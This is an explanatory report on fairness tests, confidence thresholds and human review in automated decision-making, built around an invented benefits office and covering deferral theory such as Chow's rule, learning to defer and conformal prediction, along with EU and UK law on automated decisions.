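# Fairness tests, confidence thresholds and human review in automated decision-making

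## What the checks are and why organisations use them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide, or recommend, how an organisation treats a person. Welfare offices use it to flag applications that may contain errors, employers use it to sort job applicants, banks use it to grant or refuse loans, and hospitals use it to order waiting lists. In most of these systems, a statistical model calculates a score from the organisation's information about a case, and a rule sets the action for each score. Many organisations add three checks to such a system. A fairness test compares how the system treats different groups and sets a pass mark for the result. A confidence threshold stops the system from deciding cases where its confidence is too low. A human reviewer handles the cases that the system refers.

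Organisations need these checks because the software replaces staff who could use discretion and explain their decisions. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for company boards and managers, describes a bank that trains a model on the transactions of past customers, some of whom repaid their loans and some of whom did not. The model estimates each new applicant's probability of repaying, and the bank lends or refuses largely on that basis. Previously, management wrote the rules, and front-line staff applied them and used discretion where the rules were silent. The model cannot use discretion, so management has to state its aims more precisely than it did with staff. Auditors, who used to ask a clerk for her reasons, may be unable to read the machine-generated rules. Human review restores some of the discretion, and testing and monitoring restore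 some of the supervision. The guide also warns that organisations have an incentive to underestimate risk where assessing it leaves room for judgement, which applies to every pass mark an organisation sets for itself.

### One application, from score to stopping rule

In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model to estimate the probability that an application for housing benefit contains an error. One application scores 0.62. The office has set its decision threshold at 0.50, so the system labels this application "error" and the office withholds payment until the applicant has resolved the problem. The office pays applications that score below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more errors, but it would also delay payment to more applicants who had made none.

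Before release, the office ran the model on 10,000 old applications that caseworkers had checked in full, so the office knew which ones contained errors. A confusion matrix is a table that compares a model's predictions with the correct answers.

| | Contains an error | Contains no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above 0.50) | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
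| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of applications that actually contain an error, which is 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of correct applications that the model flags, which is 900 of 9,000, also 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applications that are correct, which is 900 of 1,500, or 60%. The false positive rate and the false discovery rate count the same 900 applications but divide by different totals, so an office that wants to reassure the public can accurately quote the 10%, and a critic can accurately quote the 60%.

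The false discovery rate also depends on the base rate. Suppose only 5% of applications contained errors, and the model still caught 60% of them and still flagged 10% of the correct ones. It would then flag 300 applications with errors and 950 without, and the false discovery rate would rise to 76%, although the model would be no worse at distinguishing the two kinds.

The table also shows that the model's scores are poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are correct. For example, 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% should turn out as predicted. Every flagged application had a score above 0.50, so if the scores were calibrated, more than half of the flagged applications would contain errors. Only 40% do, so the model overestimates how likely these applications are to contain errors.

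The fairness test is next. Of the 10,000 old applications, 6,000 came from group A and 4,000 from group B. The model flagged 720 in group A (12%) and 780 in group B (19.5%). The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If "selected" means cleared for payment, the rates are 88% for group A and 80.5% for group B, and the ratio is 0.91. That is above the 0.80 threshold that many organisations take from the four-fifths rule in American employment practice. But the model flags people in group B more than one and a half times as often as those in group A. The pass mark means little unless the office decides which comparison counts before it looks at the results.

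The office must know who belongs to which group to run the test, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows organisations that use high-risk systems, and no longer only the firms that build them, to process such data in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One reason given in its recitals is bias in eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences.

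After the model passes and the office releases it, the application with the score of 0.62 is checked against the confidence threshold. The system may act alone only if its confidence in its verdict is at least 90%. Here it has 62% confidence that there is an error, so it defers the application to a human. With a score of 0.04, it would have 96% confidence that nothing is wrong and would pay without human review. Researchers call a model that withholds its output on some cases a selective predictor, and the share of cases it decides without deferral its coverage. If 7,000 of 10,000 applications meet the threshold, coverage is 70%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and lengthens the queue for human review.

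A gate sends some cases to human review without making the model more accurate. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) describes a gate that works on whole communities instead of single cases, allowing automated enforcement only in communities whose record meets set levels over at least 25 decisions. This confines automation to places where the error rate is acceptably low, but does not directly lower the rate across the whole caseload. Outcomes in the remaining cases depend on the human reviewers. A gate also relies on the model's confidence scores. If the model overstates its confidence, as the one in the table does, some of the decisions that clear a 90% gate have a much lower chance of being correct.

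The deferred application waits for a reviewer. If a reviewer gets through 20 files a day, 3,000 deferred files take 150 working days of staff time, or three weeks for a team of ten. The wait harms an applicant whose rent is due, even if the application is eventually approved. When a reviewer opens the file, he finds that the鈥渆rror鈥 is a payslip covering five weeks instead of four, and he approves the payment. This is an override, a decision that departs from the system's output, and the office logs it with the score, the verdict and his reason. He could instead have glanced at the flag and agreed with it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny automation bias. An override log alone will not reveal it, because a nearly empty log could mean either that the model is very good or that the reviewer is inattentive.

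After release the office monitors the system, but nobody checks the applications that the system pays automatically. The office therefore doesn't know how many of them contain errors and can no longer fill in the lower row of its table. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, deal with a related problem in payment fraud and disputes, where nobody can observe whether a blocked transaction would have gone bad. They propose that an unreviewed case should never count as a clean one, and that records should distinguish outcomes that are confirmed, judged by an analyst, unresolved, or unobservable because someone intervened. They also propose leaving a random sample of cases without intervention. The equivalent in a benefits office would be to fully check a random sample of the applications that the system paid.

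Last, the office needs a rule for switching the system off, for instance when the monthly impact ratio falls below the pass mark. The rule is easy to write, but with the system off, reviewers who used to see 3,000 applications must handle all 10,000. An office that has cut its staff to fit 70% coverage will therefore have strong reasons to leave the system on.

### Deferral, sign-off and triage

"A human in the loop" can describe at least three arrangements, which this report calls deferral, sign-off and triage. Under deferral, humans decide only the deferred cases, as in the benefits office above. Under sign-off, a human signs off every output. Under triage, the score determines how much human attention a case gets, or how soon. Evidence on one arrangement does not apply to the others.

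All three checks are in use. Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, interviewed practitioners about 20 deployed AI systems and drew a diagram of each workflow with them. One of the systems, at an insurer, uses deferral. If a claim is simple and the system is highly confident that the insurer should deny it, the system denies it; otherwise a claims analyst decides. The customer can appeal only after the decision. This insurer automates only denials. A system that automated only confident approvals might decide the same share of claims, but its mistakes would harm different people.

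A lender in the collection uses sign-off. Its system makes a recommendation, credit officers make the final decision, and the number of officers who must review an application depends partly on the loan size. A hospital uses triage for CT scans. Its system flags anomalies and gives each scan a priority score, and radiologists read the high-risk scans first. Radiologists still write the reports and use the system's findings only if they agree with them. A patient whose scan gets a low score waits longer. In a benefits office, the consequences of triage can be more serious than delay if a low score leads to a two-minute look at the file and a high score leads to a home visit.

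Each form of human review misses different mistakes. Under deferral, the dangerous mistakes are the ones the model makes with high confidence, because no human sees them. Under sign-off, a human sees every case, but thousands of them are routine and correct, so reviewers are most prone to automation bias. Under triage, a doctor makes the decision, but a patient the model wrongly scores as low priority still waits at the back of the queue.

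Jorgensen and colleagues sort their 20 systems by whether and how a human can affect the final output. Four are autonomous, four (including the insurer's) are "conditionally autonomous", five (including the lender's) need human approval, and seven (including the CT system) are human-led with AI assistance, the level with the most human oversight. The scale is useful, but it does not capture how a score changes the order in which people review cases and how closely they review them, which is the only effect a triage system has.

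The collection is small and the researchers recruited through their own networks, so its proportions may not hold more widely. The researchers also say that it cannot show whether the oversight works. It does show that some of these arrangements come about informally. Apart from the high-risk financial case, the conditionally autonomous systems relied on what the study calls ad-hoc practice, the loosest of its five levels of institutional oversight. In one of them, a tool that gives students feedback on quizzes, the developer chooses the safety checks and their thresholds. Most of the practitioners could not identify any best-practice guidelines for AI governance.

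### The pipeline written as rules

The part of the pipeline that handles single cases fits in a few lines:

```
verdict    = "error" if score > 0.50, otherwise "no error"
confidence = score if verdict is "error", otherwise 1 - score
if confidence >= 0.90: act on the verdict
otherwise:             send the case to a reviewer
```

Rules for releasing a system take a similar form. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes such rules for software in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. Each quality metric is set to one of three modes: observe, review or block. If a test case has no metric results, the gate returns "not evaluable". If a metric in block mode fails, the gate blocks the case. If a metric in review mode fails, the case goes to a human. Otherwise the case passes, since failures in observe mode are reported but don't affect the decision. The gate also has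 a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data, that block the case even if somebody has set the metric to "observe" by mistake. A fairness test could well use the "not evaluable" outcome for groups too small to judge, such as one with a dozen applicants, which a careless set-up would pass.

Raghav and colleagues, who all work for the company SuperAgentX AI, include a release rule with a fairness test in a set of proposed extensions. In their example, the rule blocks the release of a fraud-detection model if the lowest impact ratio is below 0.80, if false positives in any segment exceed 0.06, or if the alert rate, the share of cases flagged, exceeds 0.05. A separate rule requires a human validator to approve the release. They call the three thresholds illustrative and warn against reading them as regulatory or operational standards. Their policy engine reached 94.1% accuracy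 on a benchmark of 1,400 scenarios, but the benchmark measures whether the engine returns the expected decision, so the result is not evidence that a release rule of this kind protects anybody.

The rule stops the release in the invented benefits office example. The impact ratio of 0.91 passes, but the model flags 15% of all applications, three times the limit. Its overall false positive rate is 10%, so at least one segment must be above 0.06, if the rule uses the same false positive rate (it does not give the denominator).

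If the office then raises its decision threshold until the model flags only 5% of applications, there will be 500 flags for 1,000 applications with errors, so at least half of the errors will go through. Even if all 500 flags were wrong, the overall false positive rate would be 5.6%, so the limit of 0.06 could be exceeded only within a segment. The fairness condition also becomes much harder to breach. If "selected" means cleared for payment, a group fails only when the model flags more than a fifth of it, which cannot happen under a 5% cap to any group that makes up at least a quarter of the applicants. In this office, the limit based on how many alerts the staff can handle would therefore constrain the system more than the other two, which a reader who saw the three thresholds side by side would probably not guess.

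### What the law asks

In the European Union, the main duty to provide for human oversight comes from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

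These duties concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that reviewers must catch, or include a test of whether they catch any. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

The duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the original date as 2 August 2026 and includes employment and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. A benefits system would normally fall within those fields. Late technical standards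 contributed to the delay. Systems already in service on the new dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city could therefore start using a scoring model in November 2027 and run it unchanged for well over two years before Article 14 applied to it, while a private lender with an unchanged model would face no deadline.

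Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates decisions rather than systems. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied it to SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to the score even when a bank employee makes the final lending decision.

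Britain used to have a very similar rule. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, a law firm's commentary, likens the British regulation to the European one and says the old UK Article 22 largely prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retrospective, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, as saying that a prohibition with exceptions has become a right of challenge with safeguards.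 Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Much then depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement, which ministers may define by regulation for particular kinds of case. The parallel rules for law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, require anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved in reconsidering a decision to consider how far profiling produced the conclusion. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector written with the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for review that is timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft from May, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human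 involvement inconsistently.

If the invented office were British, the system's refusal of an application at a score of 0.95 would be a solely automated decision, and the applicant could demand human intervention. The application that scored 0.62 is less clear. A reviewer opened the file and read the payslip, so the decision probably falls outside these provisions. If he had confirmed the flag without reading anything, it would probably fall within them, though the office's records might look exactly the same.

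## Theory of confidence thresholds and deferral

The invented benefits office set its confidence threshold at 90% without explaining why. In theory, three quantities determine the right threshold: how much harm a wrong decision does, how much a review costs, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

### Chow's rule

The calculation comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the best expected result. In 1970 he published what is now called Chow's rule. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and passing a case to a human has a loss of c. If the model's decision has probability p of being right, the expected loss from acting on it is 1 − p. The system should therefore act when 1 − p is at most c, which means when its confidence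 p is at least 1 − c, and pass the case on otherwise.

With two possible verdicts, the rule puts two cut-offs on the score. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the system gives the positive verdict for any score above 0.8, the negative verdict for any score below 0.2, and no verdict in between. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that the cost c also has to be below 0.5. A coin toss between the two verdicts has an average cost of 0.5, so passing a case on is never worthwhile if c is higher than that.

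Many organisations cannot express the cost of a review in the same units as the cost of a mistake, so they set a target instead, such as "at most 5% of automated decisions may be wrong" or "at least 70% of cases must be automated". Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best policy has the same form whether an organisation states a cost, a target error rate or a target coverage. The policy ranks cases by expected loss and sends those above a threshold to review, and only the threshold differs.

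The error risk accepted for a single case can be much higher than the target for the average error rate. Suppose 6,000 cases carry a 2% risk of error, 1,000 carry 8%, 1,000 carry 20%, and the rest are riskier still. Automating the first 8,000 would produce 400 wrong decisions, or 5%. An office that automates as much as a 5% target allows would therefore include the 1,000 cases with a 20% risk.

### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

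Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss c to each deferred case and leaves out errors made by reviewers. If reviewers get a share h of cases wrong, and each error by a reviewer or the model has a loss of 1, the expected loss from deferring a case is c + h. The office should then automate a case only if the model's chance of error is at most c + h.

If c = 0.05 and h = 0.08, their sum is 0.13, so the confidence threshold should be 87%. With a perfect reviewer, it would be 95%. A case with a 10% risk of error should therefore be automated, at an expected cost of 0.10 rather than 0.13 for review, but a perfect reviewer would reduce the cost to 0.05. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove the version without a review cost, in which the system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best verdict. They add that the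 analysis can easily include a cost of consulting the expert.

Less reliable reviewers justify more automation, so an office that has never measured its reviewers' error rate, h, cannot know where to set its confidence threshold. A threshold of 90% is right only if h and the review cost, c, add up to 0.10. If c is 0.05, for example, a 90% threshold is right only if reviewers are wrong in one case in twenty.

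The review cost can also vary from case to case, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If checking a payslip costs 0.02 and going through a self-employed applicant's accounts costs 0.20, the confidence thresholds with h = 0.08 are 90% and 72%. The rule therefore allows automated decisions at lower confidence for people with complicated finances, because their files cost more to review.

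### Unequal costs

The two kinds of mistake rarely do the same damage. Suppose that wrongly withholding a housing payment costs 1, and wrongly paying costs 0.25 because the office can usually recover the money. Let p now stand for the probability that the application contains an error, and let the reviewer be wrong in 8% of cases of either kind. The expected costs are:

```
withhold automatically:  1 - p
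pay automatically:       0.25 p
defer to a reviewer:     0.05 + 0.08 × [(1 - p) + 0.25 p]
```

Withholding automatically has a lower expected loss than deferring only when p is at least about 0.93, while paying automatically does whenever p is at most about 0.42. The office should therefore pay without review at about 58% confidence but withhold without review only at about 93%. Franc and colleagues' result covers such cases because it allows any table of losses. The system picks the verdict with the lowest expected loss and defers if that loss exceeds the loss from deferring.

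The gates depend on whose losses the table counts. If the office counts overpayments in full and an applicant's missed rent at a quarter, the two costs swap, and so do the gates. The office would then withhold payment at 58% confidence. An insurer that automates only denials is closer to this swapped table than to the original, which its customers would presumably prefer.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

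All these rules use the true probability of error, but the office has only the model's estimate. Suppose the model assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 cases, and only 85% of its verdicts are right. The cases clear the 87% gate, so the office acts on them, expecting 50 wrong decisions and getting 150. The average loss from acting is 0.15 per case, compared with 0.13 for deferral, so the office should have deferred the whole batch.

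If 88% of the verdicts had been right, the model would still be badly calibrated, but the gate would have produced the correct decision. Hendrickx and colleagues note more generally that a confidence score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, and that an accurate ranking of cases is often enough. An office that finds its model overconfident by a steady margin can keep the model and raise the gate to the stated confidence at which 87% of verdicts are actually right.

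This remedy fails when the model is overconfident about some cases and not others. Suppose half of the batch are employees and half are self-employed, and that when the model states 95% confidence, it is right 97% of the time for employees and 73% of the time for the self-employed. The average is still 85%. A higher threshold for everyone would send the employees' files to review for no benefit, and a lower one would let the self-employed cases through without review. As Hendrickx and colleagues put it, a single threshold rests on the assumption that confidence is equally calibrated and accurate everywhere.

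Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, there may be no single threshold that picks out the right cases to reject. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class. For any given share of rejected cases, separate thresholds can do at least as well as one, because one could always set them equal. They trained two classifiers on 5,124 pixels from images of English farmland and used them to sort another 5,820 into five classes, such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy as the share of rejected pixels went from 0 to 20%. But they used the test data to choose the thresholds, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

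A confidence gate misses some unusual cases. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where similar past cases received different verdicts, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. Many common classifiers learn only the boundary between the verdicts, not how unusual a case is. Such a model could be very confident about an application that contains a type of document absent from its training data. To catch that application, the office needs a second check, in addition to its 90% gate, that compares each application with the training data.

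### Correcting for a changed base rate

Calibration can also fail because the population has changed. For one kind of change there is an exact correction. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an application contains an error are the product of two factors. One is the prior odds, meaning the odds across the whole population. The other is how much more common such an application is among those with errors than among those without. If only the base rate has changed, the second factor stays the same, and therefore:

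```
corrected odds = model's odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)
```

In the benefits office, errors fall from 10% of applications to 5%. The prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/19, a ratio of about 0.47. Multiplying by this ratio lowers the odds for an application with a score of 0.90 from 9 to 4.3, or a probability of 81%. This is now below the 87% threshold, so the office should defer the application. An application with a score of 0.20 drops to about 11%, and the office can now pay it without review.

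The correction is much larger if the developer trained the model on an artificial mix of applications. Errors are rare, so a developer may build a training set in which half of the applications contain one. The prior odds of an error are then 1 in the training set but 1/9 among real applications, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to a true probability of 50%. Changing the mix can also help when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Elkan (2001) proves in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* how to adjust the proportion of negative examples so that a learning method that treats all mistakes as equally bad still yields the best decisions.

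The formula requires the new base rate, which gives the office another reason to check a random sample of all applications in full. It also works only if applications with errors still look as they used to. If the office introduces a new form and applicants make a new kind of mistake on it, the second factor changes too, and the correction will be wrong by an unknown amount.

### Why the hardest cases are not always the ones to hand over

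A single number h doesn't show that reviewers are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unsure about a form without pigment. A confidence gate would pass these cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse than the model at recognising this form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain verdict. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

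The same thing can happen in the benefits office. Its reviewers are wrong in 8% of cases on average, but that average combines two very different groups of files.

| | Applications | Model wrong | Reviewer wrong | Cost per case if automated | Cost per case if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed accounts | 1,000 | 20% | 28% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Payslips | 4,000 | 10% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.08 |

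The 87% gate defers the accounts and automates the payslips, with a total cost of 730 and 680 wrong decisions. The opposite policy has a total cost of 520 and 320 wrong decisions, but it needs four times as many reviews, and the office may not have enough staff to do them.

Madras and colleagues call their solution learning to defer. During training, the system's loss is the model's loss on cases the model decides and the human's actual loss on cases it passes to the human. Older methods apply a fixed penalty to each case passed on, which is equivalent to assuming that the human does equally well on all of them. Madras and colleagues also point out that a decision-maker may be biased against one group, in which case the choice of cases to defer affects fairness as well as accuracy.

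An office could train a model as usual, separately estimate how often reviewers are right, and compare the two to decide who handles each case. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to fit all the cases. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only draw a straight line. If the model is trained on both groups, the line is a compromise and probably separates the verdicts in neither. Fitting the line to the smaller group alone would work better, since the expert can handle the larger one. This requires training the model and the deferral rule together.

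### The surrogate loss

Training needs a quantity to minimise. The obvious one is the number of wrong final decisions, but that number changes in jumps as the model's settings change, which makes it very hard for an algorithm to minimise. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute whose minimum leads to the same decisions. The model of Mozannar and Sontag produces a number g for each possible verdict and one more for "defer", and it takes the option with the highest number. For a training case with correct answer y and expert's answer m, the loss is:

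```
loss = - log(share of y)  -  [m = y] × log(share of "defer")

share of an option = exp(g of that option) / sum of exp(g) over all options
```

The shares of all the options add up to 1. The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it is large when the correct verdict has a small share. If the expert was right, the bracket in the second term equals 1, and a larger share for "defer" lowers that term. If the expert was wrong, the bracket equals 0 and only the first term remains, so the model has to learn to classify the case itself.

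At the minimum, each verdict's share is proportional to its probability of being correct, and the share of "defer" is proportional to the expert's probability of being correct. For the payslips, these probabilities are 0.90 for the model's best verdict, 0.10 for the other verdict and 0.97 for the reviewer. Dividing by their sum of 1.97 gives shares of 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49, so the system defers. For the self-employed accounts, the shares are 0.47, 0.12 and 0.42, so the system decides.

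This version leaves out the cost of review. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) gives a general form that replaces the bracket with 1 minus the cost of deferral, which can combine the expert's error with a fixed fee.

Mozannar and Sontag also allow a weight, α, on the first term for cases where the expert was right. Setting α below 1 makes training focus less on those cases and more on the ones the expert got wrong. The resulting model depends on its reviewers, so if an office later cuts the review team and automates everything, the model will be least accurate on the kinds of cases the reviewers used to get right.

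The guarantee that the minimum leads to the best decisions holds for a model that could learn any pattern, but real models are limited. Mao and colleagues report that the 2020 loss lacks a second guarantee, which would cover limited models. Even if some setting of such a model, combined with the expert, would make no mistakes, minimising the loss may fail to find it. They construct a family of losses and show that some of them have both guarantees.

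All of this requires records that contain both an expert's decision and the correct answer for each case. The benefits office has the correct answers for its 10,000 old applications. It would also need to know what an ordinary reviewer, with twenty files to finish that day, would have decided on each. Madras and colleagues suggest that the decisions could come from many people, since there are common patterns in how people decide.

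### Several experts, and experts who receive advice

More recent work covers organisations with more than one expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how researchers extended the earlier losses to this case, and finds that the extended versions also lack the guarantee. Training with these losses can also lead to underfitting, where the system misses patterns in its own training data.

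*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both the expert and the information that expert will receive. The system makes both choices before it sees the information. For each expert, it finds the source with the lowest sum of expected error and fee, counting "no advice" as an option, and then compares the experts.

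Suppose a general caseworker costs 0.05 per file and is wrong in 12% of cases, a specialist costs 0.09 and is wrong in 5%, and each error costs 1. Without advice, the specialist is the better choice, with an expected cost of 0.14 against the caseworker's 0.17. Obtaining an employer's payroll record as advice costs 0.03 and reduces the caseworker's error rate to 3%, but the specialist's only to 4%. With the record, the caseworker's expected cost is 0.11, which is lower than the specialist's with or without it. The confidence gate also rises from 86% to 89%.

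Montreuil and colleagues prove that a natural way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, can make it select the wrong expert. In their example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is the best choice, but one version of the product loss leads the system to choose the second, because it counts the first expert's high penalty with advice even though the system should not request that advice. Montreuil and colleagues propose a different loss that avoids the problem.

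In the theory, advice is never harmful, because the system can always withhold it. That holds only if the system can accurately predict how each expert will respond to advice. The model's own prediction is also advice, and most organisations show it to every reviewer without checking whether it improves their decisions.

### Too few reviewers

The cost c so far covers the reviewer's time but assumes a reviewer is always free. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month, the 87% gate defers 1,800 of them, and the staff can review 1,000. If the office changes nothing, the backlog grows by 800 a month. After six months, 4,800 applications are waiting, and the office would need almost five months to clear them even if no new ones arrived.

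The office could instead review the 1,000 files with the highest risk of error and automate the other 800. If the model is wrong in 20% of those 800 and a reviewer would have been wrong in 8%, automating them adds 96 wrong decisions a month. The cut-off might then be a 27% risk of error. Since the cut-off equals the cost of a review plus the reviewer's error rate (c + h), the office is acting as if a review cost 0.19, almost four times what it pays its staff. The difference between the two costs is the value of having the reviewer check another file instead.

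A manager may prefer to have the staff review all 1,800 files, with just over half the time for each. This leads to fewer wrong decisions only if reviewers are wrong in less than 13.3% of cases, because reviewing 1,000 files carefully and automating the other 800 leaves 80 + 160 = 240 wrong decisions in this group.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study an extreme case of the problem. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms typically estimate how harmful each post is and use two fixed thresholds. They remove posts above the upper threshold, keep posts below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers.

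Lykouris and Weng criticise this practice on two grounds. First, an average estimate close to the border does not mean that review is worthwhile. One type of post may be mildly harmful almost every time, so a reviewer adds little. Another may look harmless on average but include a few very harmful posts that only a human would notice. Second, fixed thresholds do not adjust to the queue. Reviewers get more posts than they can handle in busy periods, and in quiet periods they sit idle while the system makes mistakes they could have prevented.

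For each new post, their algorithm compares the expected harm of relying on the machine's better guess for as long as people view the post with the delay that sending it to review would cause for later posts. It estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. It sends the post to review only if the harm, suitably weighted, is larger than the delay. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm assigns a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting queue length for how hard each type is to review.

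The researchers measure performance by the average extra loss compared with an ideal policy that has the same staff. This extra loss grows at least in proportion to the longest time posts stay in view if a policy uses only the machine or only humans. It grows at most with the square root of that time under their algorithm, and they prove that no deterministic policy can improve on that rate. In their simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

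The algorithm has to learn from the cases it sends to review, because only those get a human label. If it never refers a certain type of post, any errors it makes on that type go undetected. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a priority queue, which holds one post at a time, for posts whose labels would be most informative. This gives the benefits office another reason to check some applications that the model rates as safe.

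Two features of the model limit how far an office can apply it. Reviewers in the model always see the true harm of a post, so h is zero. The treatment of a case also depends on the day's workload, so a post that would go to a human on a quiet morning might not on a busy one. That may be acceptable for posts, but a benefits applicant whose file went unread because it arrived in a busy week would have a reasonable complaint.

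### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some methods have a mathematical guarantee about errors that holds however poor the model is. The best known is conformal prediction. An office takes past cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model, called the calibration set. For each case, it calculates the misfit between the model's output and the correct verdict, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to that verdict. With 999 such cases and a target of 90%, it sorts the misfits and takes the 900th smallest as the limit. For a new case, the system lists every verdict whose misfit is within the limit. It acts if the list contains exactly one verdict and defers if it contains both or neither.

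If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration set, the list contains the correct verdict with a probability of at least 90%. This is an average over all cases. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 new applications get a list with both verdicts, which always includes the correct one, and 7,000 get a single verdict, which is correct for 6,000. The lists contain the correct verdict in 9,000 cases (90%), but 1,000 of the 7,000 automated decisions (14%) are wrong.

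The average can also hide differences between groups. If the list omits the correct verdict for 8% of a group of 9,000 and 28% of a group of 1,000, that makes 720 misses in the first group and 280 in the second, again 10% overall. An office can calibrate separately for each group if it knows who belongs to which and has enough cases from each, but it still cannot guarantee anything about an individual.

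Risk-control methods let the office choose which error to limit, such as the share of automated decisions that are wrong. Suppose that in a random calibration sample, 1,000 cases score above a threshold chosen in advance, and 30 of those decisions are wrong. The office can then state with 95% confidence that the true error rate above this threshold is at most slightly over 4%. If it tries twenty thresholds and reports the best one, it needs a stricter calculation, because one may look good by luck.

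Both guarantees fail when new cases stop resembling the calibration set, for instance after a change in the base rate. They also fail if the office calibrates on the cases its reviewers decided, since those are mostly cases that were difficult for the model.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

Organisations often present human review as a second filter behind the model. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer who signs off every case catches 80% of those errors. Then 2% of cases still end in an uncaught error. If the model's output influences the reviewer so that he catches only half of the errors, the figure rises to 5%. The rate of uncaught errors is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors the reviewer misses when he can see the model's output. A test in which reviewers decide cases without seeing that output does not measure this share.

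Layers can fail together even if none influences another. Montreuil and colleagues give an example with two decision-makers. The first is wrong in 20% of cases. The second is wrong in 10% of the cases that the first gets right and 60% of those that the first gets wrong, so its overall error rate is also 20% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6). Both are wrong in 12% of cases, not the 4% that multiplying their overall error rates would give. Two people who rely on the same misleading document would produce this pattern without ever speaking to each other.

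The same reasoning applies to a second reviewer. Suppose the model errs in 10% of cases. If two reviewers independently miss 20% of those errors each, 0.4% of cases end in an uncaught error. If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and therefore misses half of the errors the first one missed, the figure rises to 1%. The AI Act's requirement that two people separately confirm a biometric match is therefore much less effective if the second person sees the first one's decision before making their own.

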